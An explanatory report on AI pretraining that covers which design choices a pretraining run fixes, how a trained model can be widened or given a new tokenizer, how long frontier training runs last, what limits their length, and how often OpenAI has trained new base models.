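# Pretraining schedules and the delay before new techniques reach frontier AI models

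## What does a pretraining run fix in a model, and what can be changed later?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece comes next. Its predictions depend on its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output, and on its weights, the adjustable numbers used in those calculations. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions come close to real text.

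Training happens in stages, and the first, the pretraining run, is usually by far the longest. In it, a model starts from random weights and learns to predict text and other data. The result is a base model, on which the developer builds later versions.

Laboratories start new pretraining runs months to years apart. Some improvements, such as a new architecture, normally arrive with a new run, while a better prompt can reach users the same day. Part of the adoption lag, the time between a technique's first publication and the release of a frontier model that uses it, may therefore be a wait for the next run. This wait also matters to forecasts of AI progress. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a self-described rough research note, examines whether the wait would delay a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress driven by AI systems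 that improve AI software, without growth in computing hardware.

### One model from design to serving

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes detailed reports on its models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes one of them, V4-Pro, closely enough for readers to follow it through every stage.

The designers first settled V4-Pro's shape. The model is a transformer, the standard type of language model, with 61 layers. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), a list of 7,168 numbers passes through the layers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A separate component, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000. In each layer, an attention part carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part then works on each position separately. The feed-forward part is divided into 384 small networks, called experts. Six of these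 work on any given token, along with one additional expert that works on every token, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights are active for each token. Each layer adds its output to the list through a residual connection; V4 expands this into four parallel lists with learned rules for mixing them.

DeepSeek then pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens. It used a recent optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights and the older AdamW for the rest; an optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into weight adjustments. During the run, DeepSeek lengthened the training sequences in steps from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The model started with dense attention. At the 64,000-token step, after a short warm-up for the component that selects text, DeepSeek switched to sparse attention, in which each position uses only a selection of the earlier text. The model had by then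 trained on more than a trillion tokens, so attention can be changed in a model that has already learned a great deal, at least when its designers planned for the change.

Continued pretraining is further training of an existing base model on large amounts of data, before post-training. Developers call it mid-training when it is a planned stage, and DeepSeek used this stage of V4's training to add data on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes architecture optimization among mid-training methods, and *OctoThinker* (2025) also allows for architectural changes that make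 a model cheaper to run.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, shows that shifts in data can be modest. The model's mid-training had three steps, with sequences of 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Across these steps, the share of agentic data rose from 1.5% to 3.3%, while the share of replayed pretraining data, which kept the coverage broad, fell from 13% to 9%.

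Post-training applies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a base model to shape its behaviour and reasoning. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. In the same stage, it trained the model to work with its expert weights in a coarse 4-bit number format. These steps can change the values of the weights, but they leave the number of layers, the width and the vocabulary as they were.

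Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. Changes at this stage affect how the model runs or what context and tools it receives, but they leave the learned weights unchanged or only compress them. For example, DeepSeek stores intermediate results on disk so that requests with the same opening do not repeat the same work. Its "Think Max" mode involves both serving and training, because it combines an instruction at the start of the prompt with reinforcement learning that allowed longer reasoning.

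The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) breaks down the computation used for the previous generation by stage. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), the extension from 4,000-token to 128,000-token sequences took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Pretraining therefore used about 96% of the computation. V4's post-training appears to require much more computation because the specialists must be trained first, so the 2024 split is a poor guide to current models. It does show why a developer would hesitate to repeat pretraining for one improvement.

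### Why learned weights fit only their own design

The example is a toy model with a width of 4, a vocabulary of 10 tokens, and a single layer whose feed-forward part has 8 hidden units. Its weights are stored in matrices, and an 8 × 4 matrix turns a list of 4 numbers into a list of 8. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the table, bold type marks the matrices whose old weights no longer fit after a change.

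| Matrix | Original shape | Hidden units 8 → 12 | Width 4 → 6 | Vocabulary 10 → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 10 × 4 | 10 × 4 | **10 × 6** | **12 × 4** |
| Attention (four matrices) | 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 | **6 × 6** | 4 × 4 |
| Feed-forward, first | 8 × 4 | **12 × 4** | **8 × 6** | 8 × 4 |
| Feed-forward, second | 4 × 8 | **4 × 12** | **6 × 8** | 4 × 8 |
| Output layer | 10 × 4 | 10 × 4 | **10 × 6** | **12 × 4** |

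Adding hidden units makes two matrices the wrong size. Increasing the width makes every matrix the wrong size, because each one takes in or produces the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Enlarging the vocabulary affects only the first and last matrices.

A new component must fit what the other layers have learned as well as their shapes. Suppose the new tokenizer also has exactly 10 tokens. Every matrix fits and the program runs, but row 7 of the embedding, which was trained to represent "cat", is now used for "ing". The later layers learned to process that row as "cat", so the output will be poor or worthless until further training corrects the mismatch. A new kind of attention causes the same problem because the surrounding layers have adapted to the old kind's output.

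DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Pro differ in this way. Both have 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, but V3's experts have 2,048 hidden units and V4-Pro's have 3,072. An expert matrix copied from V3 would be 1,024 rows short. V3 also has 256 experts in a layer, while V4-Pro has 384, so 128 of V4-Pro's experts would have no V3 counterpart to copy.

### Which choices are only usually fixed

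Engineers can fill the missing entries, and in some cases they can do it without disturbing the model. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) traces the idea back to Net2Net, a method of 2016. In the version that *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes, the engineer duplicates a hidden unit and divides its outgoing weight between the copies. If the unit has the value h and the outgoing weight w, then

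w·h = (w/2)·h + (w/2)·h,

and the wider network computes exactly what the narrower one did. An extra layer can start out neutral too. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), which deals with image models, sets the new layer's output weights to zero, so that the residual connection passes the input through unchanged. The same reasoning covers V4's parallel lists: if the mixing rules at first route everything through one list and ignore the other three, the old function survives.

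A grown network that reproduces the old function still has to learn to use its new capacity. Results are mixed. *Growing Transformers* (2025), in its review of earlier work, finds that adding depth during training often takes less compute than training the final design from scratch.

Some of the methods that *Growing Transformers* lists also freeze the older layers for part of the schedule. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarged a trained model with expert layers and found no severe loss of accuracy at the moment of growth. Adding width disrupted the model less than adding depth. However, *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* reports that the returns from reusing a model level off when it is overtrained, meaning trained on far more text than its size calls for, as frontier base models tend to be. The controlled evidence is also narrow, because *When is Warmstarting Effective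 for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) tested only added width and left depth for later work.

Tokenizers can also be replaced after pretraining. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Bielik v3, a Polish language model, replaced the tokenizer of a model they had already trained. They built each new embedding row as a weighted mix of old rows with similar meanings, because a careless swap risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it had learned. The method in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) preserves more of the old weights. It freezes every layer, keeps the embedding rows of tokens that both vocabularies share, and trains only the new rows. But *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that replacing or heavily altering a tokenizer hurts performance unless the model gets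 extensive continued pretraining. DeepSeek kept V3's tokenizer for V4 and added only a few special tokens, even though it was training a new base model.

A developer can switch optimizers at any time, because the optimizer doesn't determine the shapes of the model's matrices. In a test on a small text collection, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon cut its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 71.9% of the starting value, compared with 71.0% with Adam. That gap is small, and *MuonAll* (2025) reports an earlier test on a public model in which Muon and AdamW performed equally well. The larger obstacle is that a faster optimizer saves most of its computation during pretraining, so switching afterwards misses most of the saving. The original choice can also have a lasting effect. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses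 the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon.

Context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is much easier to change. Hugging Face extended *SmolLM3*'s context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens after its main pretraining, using 100 billion tokens of extra training and a new setting for how the model encodes positions.

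The next table sorts common changes by the earliest stage a developer normally has to return to in order to make them. "Usually" marks choices that pretraining normally fixes but later work can sometimes change.

| Change | Earliest stage to reopen | Fixed afterwards? | Way around, or remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | Pretraining run | Usually | Copy units or add neutral layers, then train further |
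| Tokenizer | Pretraining run | Usually | Build new embedding rows, then train further |
| Attention type | Pretraining run | Usually | Convert the weights, then train further |
| Residual connections | Pretraining run | Usually | Start the new connections in a neutral state |
| Expert layers | Pretraining run | Usually | Copy or enlarge existing experts |
| Optimizer | Pretraining run | Usually | A later switch works but misses most of the saving |
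| Number format used in training | Pretraining run | Usually | Post-training can adapt the weights to a coarser format |
| Data mixture | Continued pretraining | No | New data adds to the effect of the old data and does not erase it |
| Context length | Continued pretraining | No | Needs long documents and some extra training |
| Reinforcement learning | Post-training | No | Works on an existing base model |
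| Quantization (compressing the weights) | Serving | No | Works better at very low precision if post-training prepares for it |
| Prompting and tools | Serving | No | Post-training can improve the use of tools |

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim examined here is that developers can change the architecture, tokenizer or optimizer in a line of models only when they start a new pretraining run. The weak version is that they usually make these changes at a new run because the alternatives cost more or bring less benefit.

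Bielik's new tokenizer is enough to refute the strong form as a universal rule, and the grown models also count against it. The weak form is a claim about costs and results, so a fair test would compare a retrofit (an architectural change to a trained model, made by converting its weights and training it further) with a model trained afresh, using the same technique and budget. Product histories seldom offer that comparison. V4 fits the weak form well, since its new attention, new residual connections and Muon all arrived with a new base model. But DeepSeek also wanted a model more than twice the size of V3, and a company about to start a new run anyway has little reason to try a conversion first.

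Some changes that don't require a new pretraining run still take time. Forethought lists better prompting, better tool use and quantization among the improvements that apply at once, but includes fine-tuning only with a "perhaps". Large-scale reinforcement learning can use an existing base model, but it requires additional time and computation.

### The four parts of adoption lag

For a technique that does enter through a new run, the lag has four parts:

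adoption lag = validation + wait for the design freeze + training + post-training and release.

Validation is the time a laboratory needs to convince itself that a published technique works at its own scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, warns that published reports show only what worked, and one of its headings is "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is a paired test that changes one component and holds the rest constant. Before V3, DeepSeek ran such tests on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict more than one token ahead. It tested the technique at two sizes, 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion weights, and trained the larger models on 540 billion tokens. At the larger size, the technique raised the score on a programming test from 44.5 to 53.7 but lowered the score on a general knowledge test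 from 67.5 to 66.6. Mixed results like these are a reason to test at more than one size.

The tests can be very large. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's discussion of how it pretrained that model, quotes one speaker as saying "we had a number of very large de-risking runs." Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated that the compute needed for the resource-heavy ones doubles every year. A full model can also serve as the test for its successor. DeepSeek took two main parts of V3's architecture from V2, where they had already worked well.

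The second part of the delay runs from the end of validation to the design freeze, the date after which developers make no more major changes to a planned run. Its length depends on the run interval, which is the time between the design freezes of two successive base models in one line, and on when validation happens to end within that interval. This part lasts a week for a technique that is ready a week before a freeze, but almost the whole interval for one that is ready a week after.

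Training lasts from the freeze until the base model is finished. V3's pretraining took 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 chips, or about 55 days for 14.8 trillion, and Forethought puts a leading model's run at about three months. Post-training and release come last. V3's post-training used 5,000 GPU hours, which is less than three hours on the same cluster, but the calendar time must have been longer because that figure excludes preparing data, evaluating the model and getting it ready for launch.

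Only the second part is a wait for the schedule. Prompting methods and new forms of reinforcement learning also need validation and a release, so the full lag of an architectural technique overstates the delay caused by the timing of runs. Suppose 18 months pass between publication and release, with eight spent on validation, three on the run, and two on post-training and launch. The schedule accounts for the remaining five months. A retrofit could save those five months and perhaps part of the three-month run, minus the time the conversion takes.

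## How long does a pretraining run take, and what limits its length?

The three months of training in that example match what leading developers have reported. *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) included a list of training times, which Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, has since extended to July 2025. The table shows eleven language models from that list. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

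| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
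| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 3, compute rose about 1,100-fold while training time rose sixfold. More and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 190. The length of a run depends heavily on the amount of hardware. Falcon-180B took 180 days to train, while a ByteDance model that used slightly more compute took 21.

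Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Their training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, training time has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 1.2 a year.

The largest runs on the list don't show much growth in length after 2023. The six that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from GPT-4 to Grok 3, all took between 89 and 104 days. If run length had grown 1.4 times a year, GPT-4's 95 days would have become about 180 by the time of Grok 3. Six runs are too few to overturn a trend fitted to 38, but they suggest that three months has been a common choice for some time. Forethought's March 2025 estimate of about three months fits them well.

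Grok 3 is the newest model of that size on the list. More recent reports describe smaller projects with shorter runs. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, describes one training phase of about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, followed by 20 hours of long-context training, a week of mid-training and about ten days of post-training. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 55 days, which is longer than that 23-day phase but shorter than the frontier runs.

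### When a longer run stops paying

A developer can use more compute by training for longer, but a longer run has to start earlier, with the chips and methods available then. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as a formula.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and must finish by a deadline T. Whatever it can buy or use improves at a steady rate g, but it commits to its chips and training recipe at the start of the run, at time s. The useful output of the run is then proportional to

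e^(gs) × (T − s).

The first factor is the quality of what the laboratory starts with, and it grows as the laboratory waits. The second is the time left for training, which shrinks. The derivative with respect to s is

e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1].

Waiting to start the run helps until the time left before the deadline falls to 1/g, and hurts after that. The best run length is therefore 1/g, whatever the deadline.

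Epoch's newer calculation assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Growth rates add when they are expressed as natural logarithms:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year.

The best length is 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in both rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Output changes little with run length near the optimum. With the same rates, a six-month run and a twelve-month run each deliver about 94% of the output of an 8.6-month run, while a three-month run delivers 67% and an 18-month run 70%. A laboratory that wants an early release can therefore cut a run from nearly nine months to six and lose only about 6% of the output. This is one reason to treat 8.6 months as a soft ceiling rather than a forecast of what laboratories will choose.

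The formula also gives the efficiency lost by keeping the training recipe fixed during a run. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the best methods available at the end of an 8.6-month run are about 2.2 times as efficient as the ones used to train the model. For a three-month run, they are about 1.3 times as efficient.

### Why the published limits differ

Sevilla and colleagues first published their estimates in 2022 and have corrected and extended them since. The estimates range from six months to more than three years, mostly because each version is based on a different assumption about what improves while the laboratory waits.

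| What improves with waiting | Rate g (per year) | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with chips added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, newer estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

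The often-quoted limit of 14 to 15 months uses an old estimate of algorithmic progress from a study of computer vision, which found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Replacing that rate with 3 times a year accounts for nearly all of the drop in the limit to 8.6 months.

The 9.1-month figure accounts for rising budgets instead of better algorithms. Spending on training was growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so a laboratory that waited could afford a much bigger cluster. This argument only works if the laboratory has to choose its cluster at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it can spend new money as it arrives and has no reason to wait. The budget terms then cancel, and the answer returns to the 3.6 years for hardware alone.

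Epoch AI leaves budgets out of the 8.6-month estimate because it believes developers can, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. It includes hardware progress because a developer that buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

The 10.2-month case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, combines the two ideas. Developers can add chips at any time during the run, but they can't change the training recipe. This restores some of the reason to wait before starting, because the many chips added late would run old methods. The 10.2-month figure still uses the slow estimate of algorithmic progress. With the newer rates for algorithms and hardware, and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months.

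If Epoch's trend continues, frontier runs would last about seven months in autumn 2026, more than twice as long as Grok 3's, and would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a simpler limit of one year, which it projects frontier runs will reach around 2029 (interval 2026 to 2036). Epoch estimates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute would grow more slowly once runs reach the limit unless developers built or connected clusters faster.

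### How fast do algorithms improve?

The limit depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is also the least certain number in the calculation. The figure of 3 times a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year.

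Other estimates vary widely around this one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, reports higher rates than earlier work but calls them broadly consistent with it. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, but it measures the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability.

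These differences substantially change the best length for a run. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, the best run lasts about 12 months when algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, 5.7 months at a factor of 6, 4.6 months at 10 and less than three months at 60. If Ho's guess were the right input, the roughly three-month runs that laboratories have reported would be fairly close to the best length.

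Ho's estimate may be too high for this purpose because it includes improvements that don't have to be in place when the run starts. A laboratory gains nothing by waiting for those. The estimate covers post-training as well, which developers can improve after the run. Ho also thinks that better data accounts for much of the gain, and a developer can add some of that data during continued pretraining.

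Another part of the measured progress may come from using old ideas at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer language models in small experiments and extrapolated to larger ones. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the innovations it tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of about 7.9. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers would alone reduce it by a factor of 352. That switch made up 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and data made up most of the rest. A laboratory that already uses transformers gets the larger saving by using more compute, without waiting for new ideas. However, Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

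The older statistical estimates also have problems. Ho's earlier work assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. He cites a criticism that, after correcting for this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower in some cases.

Two recent estimates draw on inference prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running open models at a fixed level of performance fell by about 3 times a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled an estimate of this kind with three estimates from training and got about 2.5 times a year (0.92 log points), with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Cheaper inference doesn't by itself make training cheaper, so these results support the 3-times figure only indirectly. A range of 2 to 6 times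 a year seems reasonable for methods that are fixed when a run starts, which puts the limit on run length somewhere between six months and a year.

### Do laboratories choose run lengths this way?

The most detailed criticism of the formula is *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch researchers and Harvard students. The post examines the 95 training runs, out of an initial 746, that had enough information. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. This ruled out the strictest version of the limit, which the post puts at 5.4 months, but was consistent with the looser versions.

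The analysis also tested whether developers behave as the formula assumes. If laboratories delay runs to get better chips, the chips should be fairly new when training starts. On average they were 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. The formula also implies that, within a given year, shorter runs should have used better chips because they started later. This pattern appeared only in 2016, a year with just four runs in the data.

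They also found that longer runs delivered more computation per dollar, even among the largest runs, and concluded that developers could have gained by training for longer. This part of the evidence is weaker because the calculation assigned the full purchase price of the chips to each run, even though a company can use the same chips for other work afterward. That makes a longer run look cheaper per operation almost by definition.

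The post also explains why the assumptions fail. New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better hardware. Researchers associated with the open-source group EleutherAI told the authors that hardware and software progress are too hard to predict to plan a run around. The authors were more than 95% confident that the formula doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, but they found its upper limits plausible.

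An Epoch researcher replied in the comments that the argument holds as an upper bound. In practice, the researcher wrote, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. Sevilla and colleagues had made the related point in 2022 that if many laboratories start runs at different times, the model released with the most compute in any quarter will come from the run closest to the best length, even if nobody calculated that length. That defence requires run lengths to vary around the optimum, but the six largest runs on Epoch's list are all close to three months. Commercial pressure to release early therefore looks like a better explanation of actual run lengths than the formula.

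Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* also objected that a long run need not become out of date, because a developer can save a partly trained model, move it to new chips and improve the training method along the way. Someone who replied agreed that this is possible, but argued that new chips often favour different layer sizes and number formats from the ones the model started with, and that a change halfway through can do damage that shows up only later.

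The main example in the reply is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training took 296 days, the longest on Epoch's list, and the developers kept changing its design while it trained. Afterwards they trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. The new agent needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. The developers couldn't have started with the final design, because they learned it from the long run. This is only one comparison, and it involves game-playing agents, but it shows how much worse an upgraded run can do than a fresh one.

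### Why more chips don't shorten a run in proportion

Sevilla and colleagues note that a company that rents its chips has a strong incentive to wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on a huge number of them. But developers of the largest models have mostly used extra chips to do more training in the same time. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in a run only five days shorter. Several things limit how much faster a developer can finish the same amount of training.

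One is the critical batch size. At each step of training, the model processes a batch of text and the chips combine their results into one adjustment of the weights. Twice as many chips can process twice as large a batch in the same time. With small batches this nearly halves the number of steps, because the larger sample gives a more reliable adjustment. Once the adjustment is already reliable, more text barely improves it. The critical batch size marks the region where this happens, and a common approximation is

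steps = S × (1 + C/B),

where B is the batch size, C is the critical batch size and S is the smallest number of steps that could work even with enormous batches. When B equals C, training takes 2S steps. If the developer uses four times as many chips and makes the batch four times as large, it takes 1.25S. The run becomes 37.5% shorter, while the total compute rises 2.5 times because each step now processes four times as much text.

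Steps also have a minimum duration. Each step depends on the result of the one before, and within a step the text has to pass through the layers in order. If a run needed a million steps and each took at least two seconds, it would last at least 23 days however many chips it used. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data within and between chips starts to limit training above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that delays of this kind become an outright barrier at about 2 × 10³¹. The first threshold is about 57 times Grok 3's compute. Frontier runs would reach it in the second half of 2027 if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate in the International AI Safety Report. Much larger batches might raise these limits, but only if the critical batch size allows them.

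Communication slows even much smaller runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 60 machines. When the developers went from 16 machines to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267. These figures are presumably per chip, in which case 3.75 times as many machines did about 2.9 times as much work. The developers recovered the lost speed by changing how they divided the model among the machines. The largest runs may use several sites. According to Epoch, developers trained both GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster.

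Efficiency at scale has improved only slowly. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment that collects published figures, finds that the share of theoretical speed that chips reach in large training runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years. The commenter thinks this is because most optimisation work goes into offsetting the extra communication in larger clusters.

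Hardware failures also become more frequent as clusters grow, because one broken chip can stop the whole run. Meta's log for OPT, a language model of 2022, shows how bad this could be: Sevilla and colleagues note that the team couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for later runs. Training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours, and hardware failures caused 78% of them. (Epoch lists 89 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the 54 days probably cover only part of its training.)

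Automatic recovery let Meta spend more than 90% of that time on effective training. ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. At these sizes, failures lengthen a run by at most about a tenth. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, though, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour, and ten-minute recoveries would take up a third of the run.

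## How often do the leading laboratories train a new base model?

A laboratory that needs three months for a pretraining run could in principle finish four base models a year, one after another. OpenAI has been much slower. From May 2024 to April 2026 it released at least eight GPT models, but only three clearly had a new base.

OpenAI seldom says which base model a product uses, so the table grades the evidence for each answer. "Company statement" means OpenAI or one of its staff said so. "Press report" means the answer comes from journalists or analysts who appear to have inside information. "Outside inference" means people inferred it from prices, dates and the models' behaviour.

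| Model | Release | New base? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Press report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes | Company statement |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably not | Outside inference |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Probably not | Outside inference |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Disputed | Outside inference, against a press report |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | Probably the same base as GPT-5.2 | Outside inference |
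| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Company statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably | Outside inference; OpenAI declined to say |

### GPT-4.5 and the SemiAnalysis claim

The best-known claim about this record comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. In *TPUv7*, an article on Google's chips, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI's leading researchers had managed no "successful full-scale pre-training run" since GPT-4o that was "broadly deployed for a new frontier model". This wording allows for failed runs, smaller runs, or a finished model that few people used, so it does not mean that OpenAI had stopped pretraining.

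GPT-4.5 fits the last description. OpenAI completed the run, and the team behind it has discussed the work in public. But OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Many people found the model disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Whether the run was unsuccessful is debatable, but it would be an exaggeration to call the model "broadly deployed".

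Patel and his co-authors published their claim in November 2025, five months before GPT-5.5 was released, so that model doesn't contradict it. The claim does imply that GPT-5 had no new full-scale base model. That is compatible with Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which attributes the reduction partly to a shortage of time and of compute for experiments.

### The updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

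OpenAI publishes a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date at which its training data end. The cutoff is September 2024 for GPT-5.1; August 2025 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4; and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. Each jump suggests a new base model, but continued pretraining can also add newer data to an old one.

Users of the LessWrong forum have tried a more direct test, asking each model about people who had died in different months and plotting how often it answered correctly. Two models with the same base should do well and badly on roughly the same months. The curves for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 suggested a shared base, with the same batch of newer data added for the last three, while GPT-5.2's curve looked different.

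Some commenters concluded that GPT-5.2 had a new base, citing its price as well, which was 40% higher than GPT-5.1's. Others objected that every leak and press account treated GPT-5.5 as the first model with a new base. The test can't settle this, because a model's score also depends on how readily it guesses dates, which post-training can change. GPT-5.2 also did badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025, which could mean that an old base was trained on new data but didn't learn it well.

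OpenAI was working on pretraining at the time. Press reports in late 2025 described two internal projects, Shallotpeat and Garlic. According to Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, the company had solved key pretraining problems while developing Garlic and improved on GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Nobody outside the company has shown which released model, if any, came from either project, so a list of released base models probably leaves out some attempts.

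### GPT-5.5

In early April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman about a coming model codenamed Spud. Brockman said he thought of it "as a new base, as a new pretrain", with "maybe two years worth of research" coming to fruition in it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identified it as Spud. Brockman later confirmed this, according to *GPT-5.5 released*, a LessWrong discussion. So OpenAI has in effect said that GPT-5.5 has a new base.

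One forum reader suspected that Brockman's "I think of" was a hedge, and that Spud might be an old base model with an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. This is unlikely, because later in the same answer Brockman described reinforcement learning as a separate, later step.

The claim that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5 has weaker support. The Next Web makes the claim in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, but doesn't quote the company to support it. Axios's launch-day coverage did not mention a new base.

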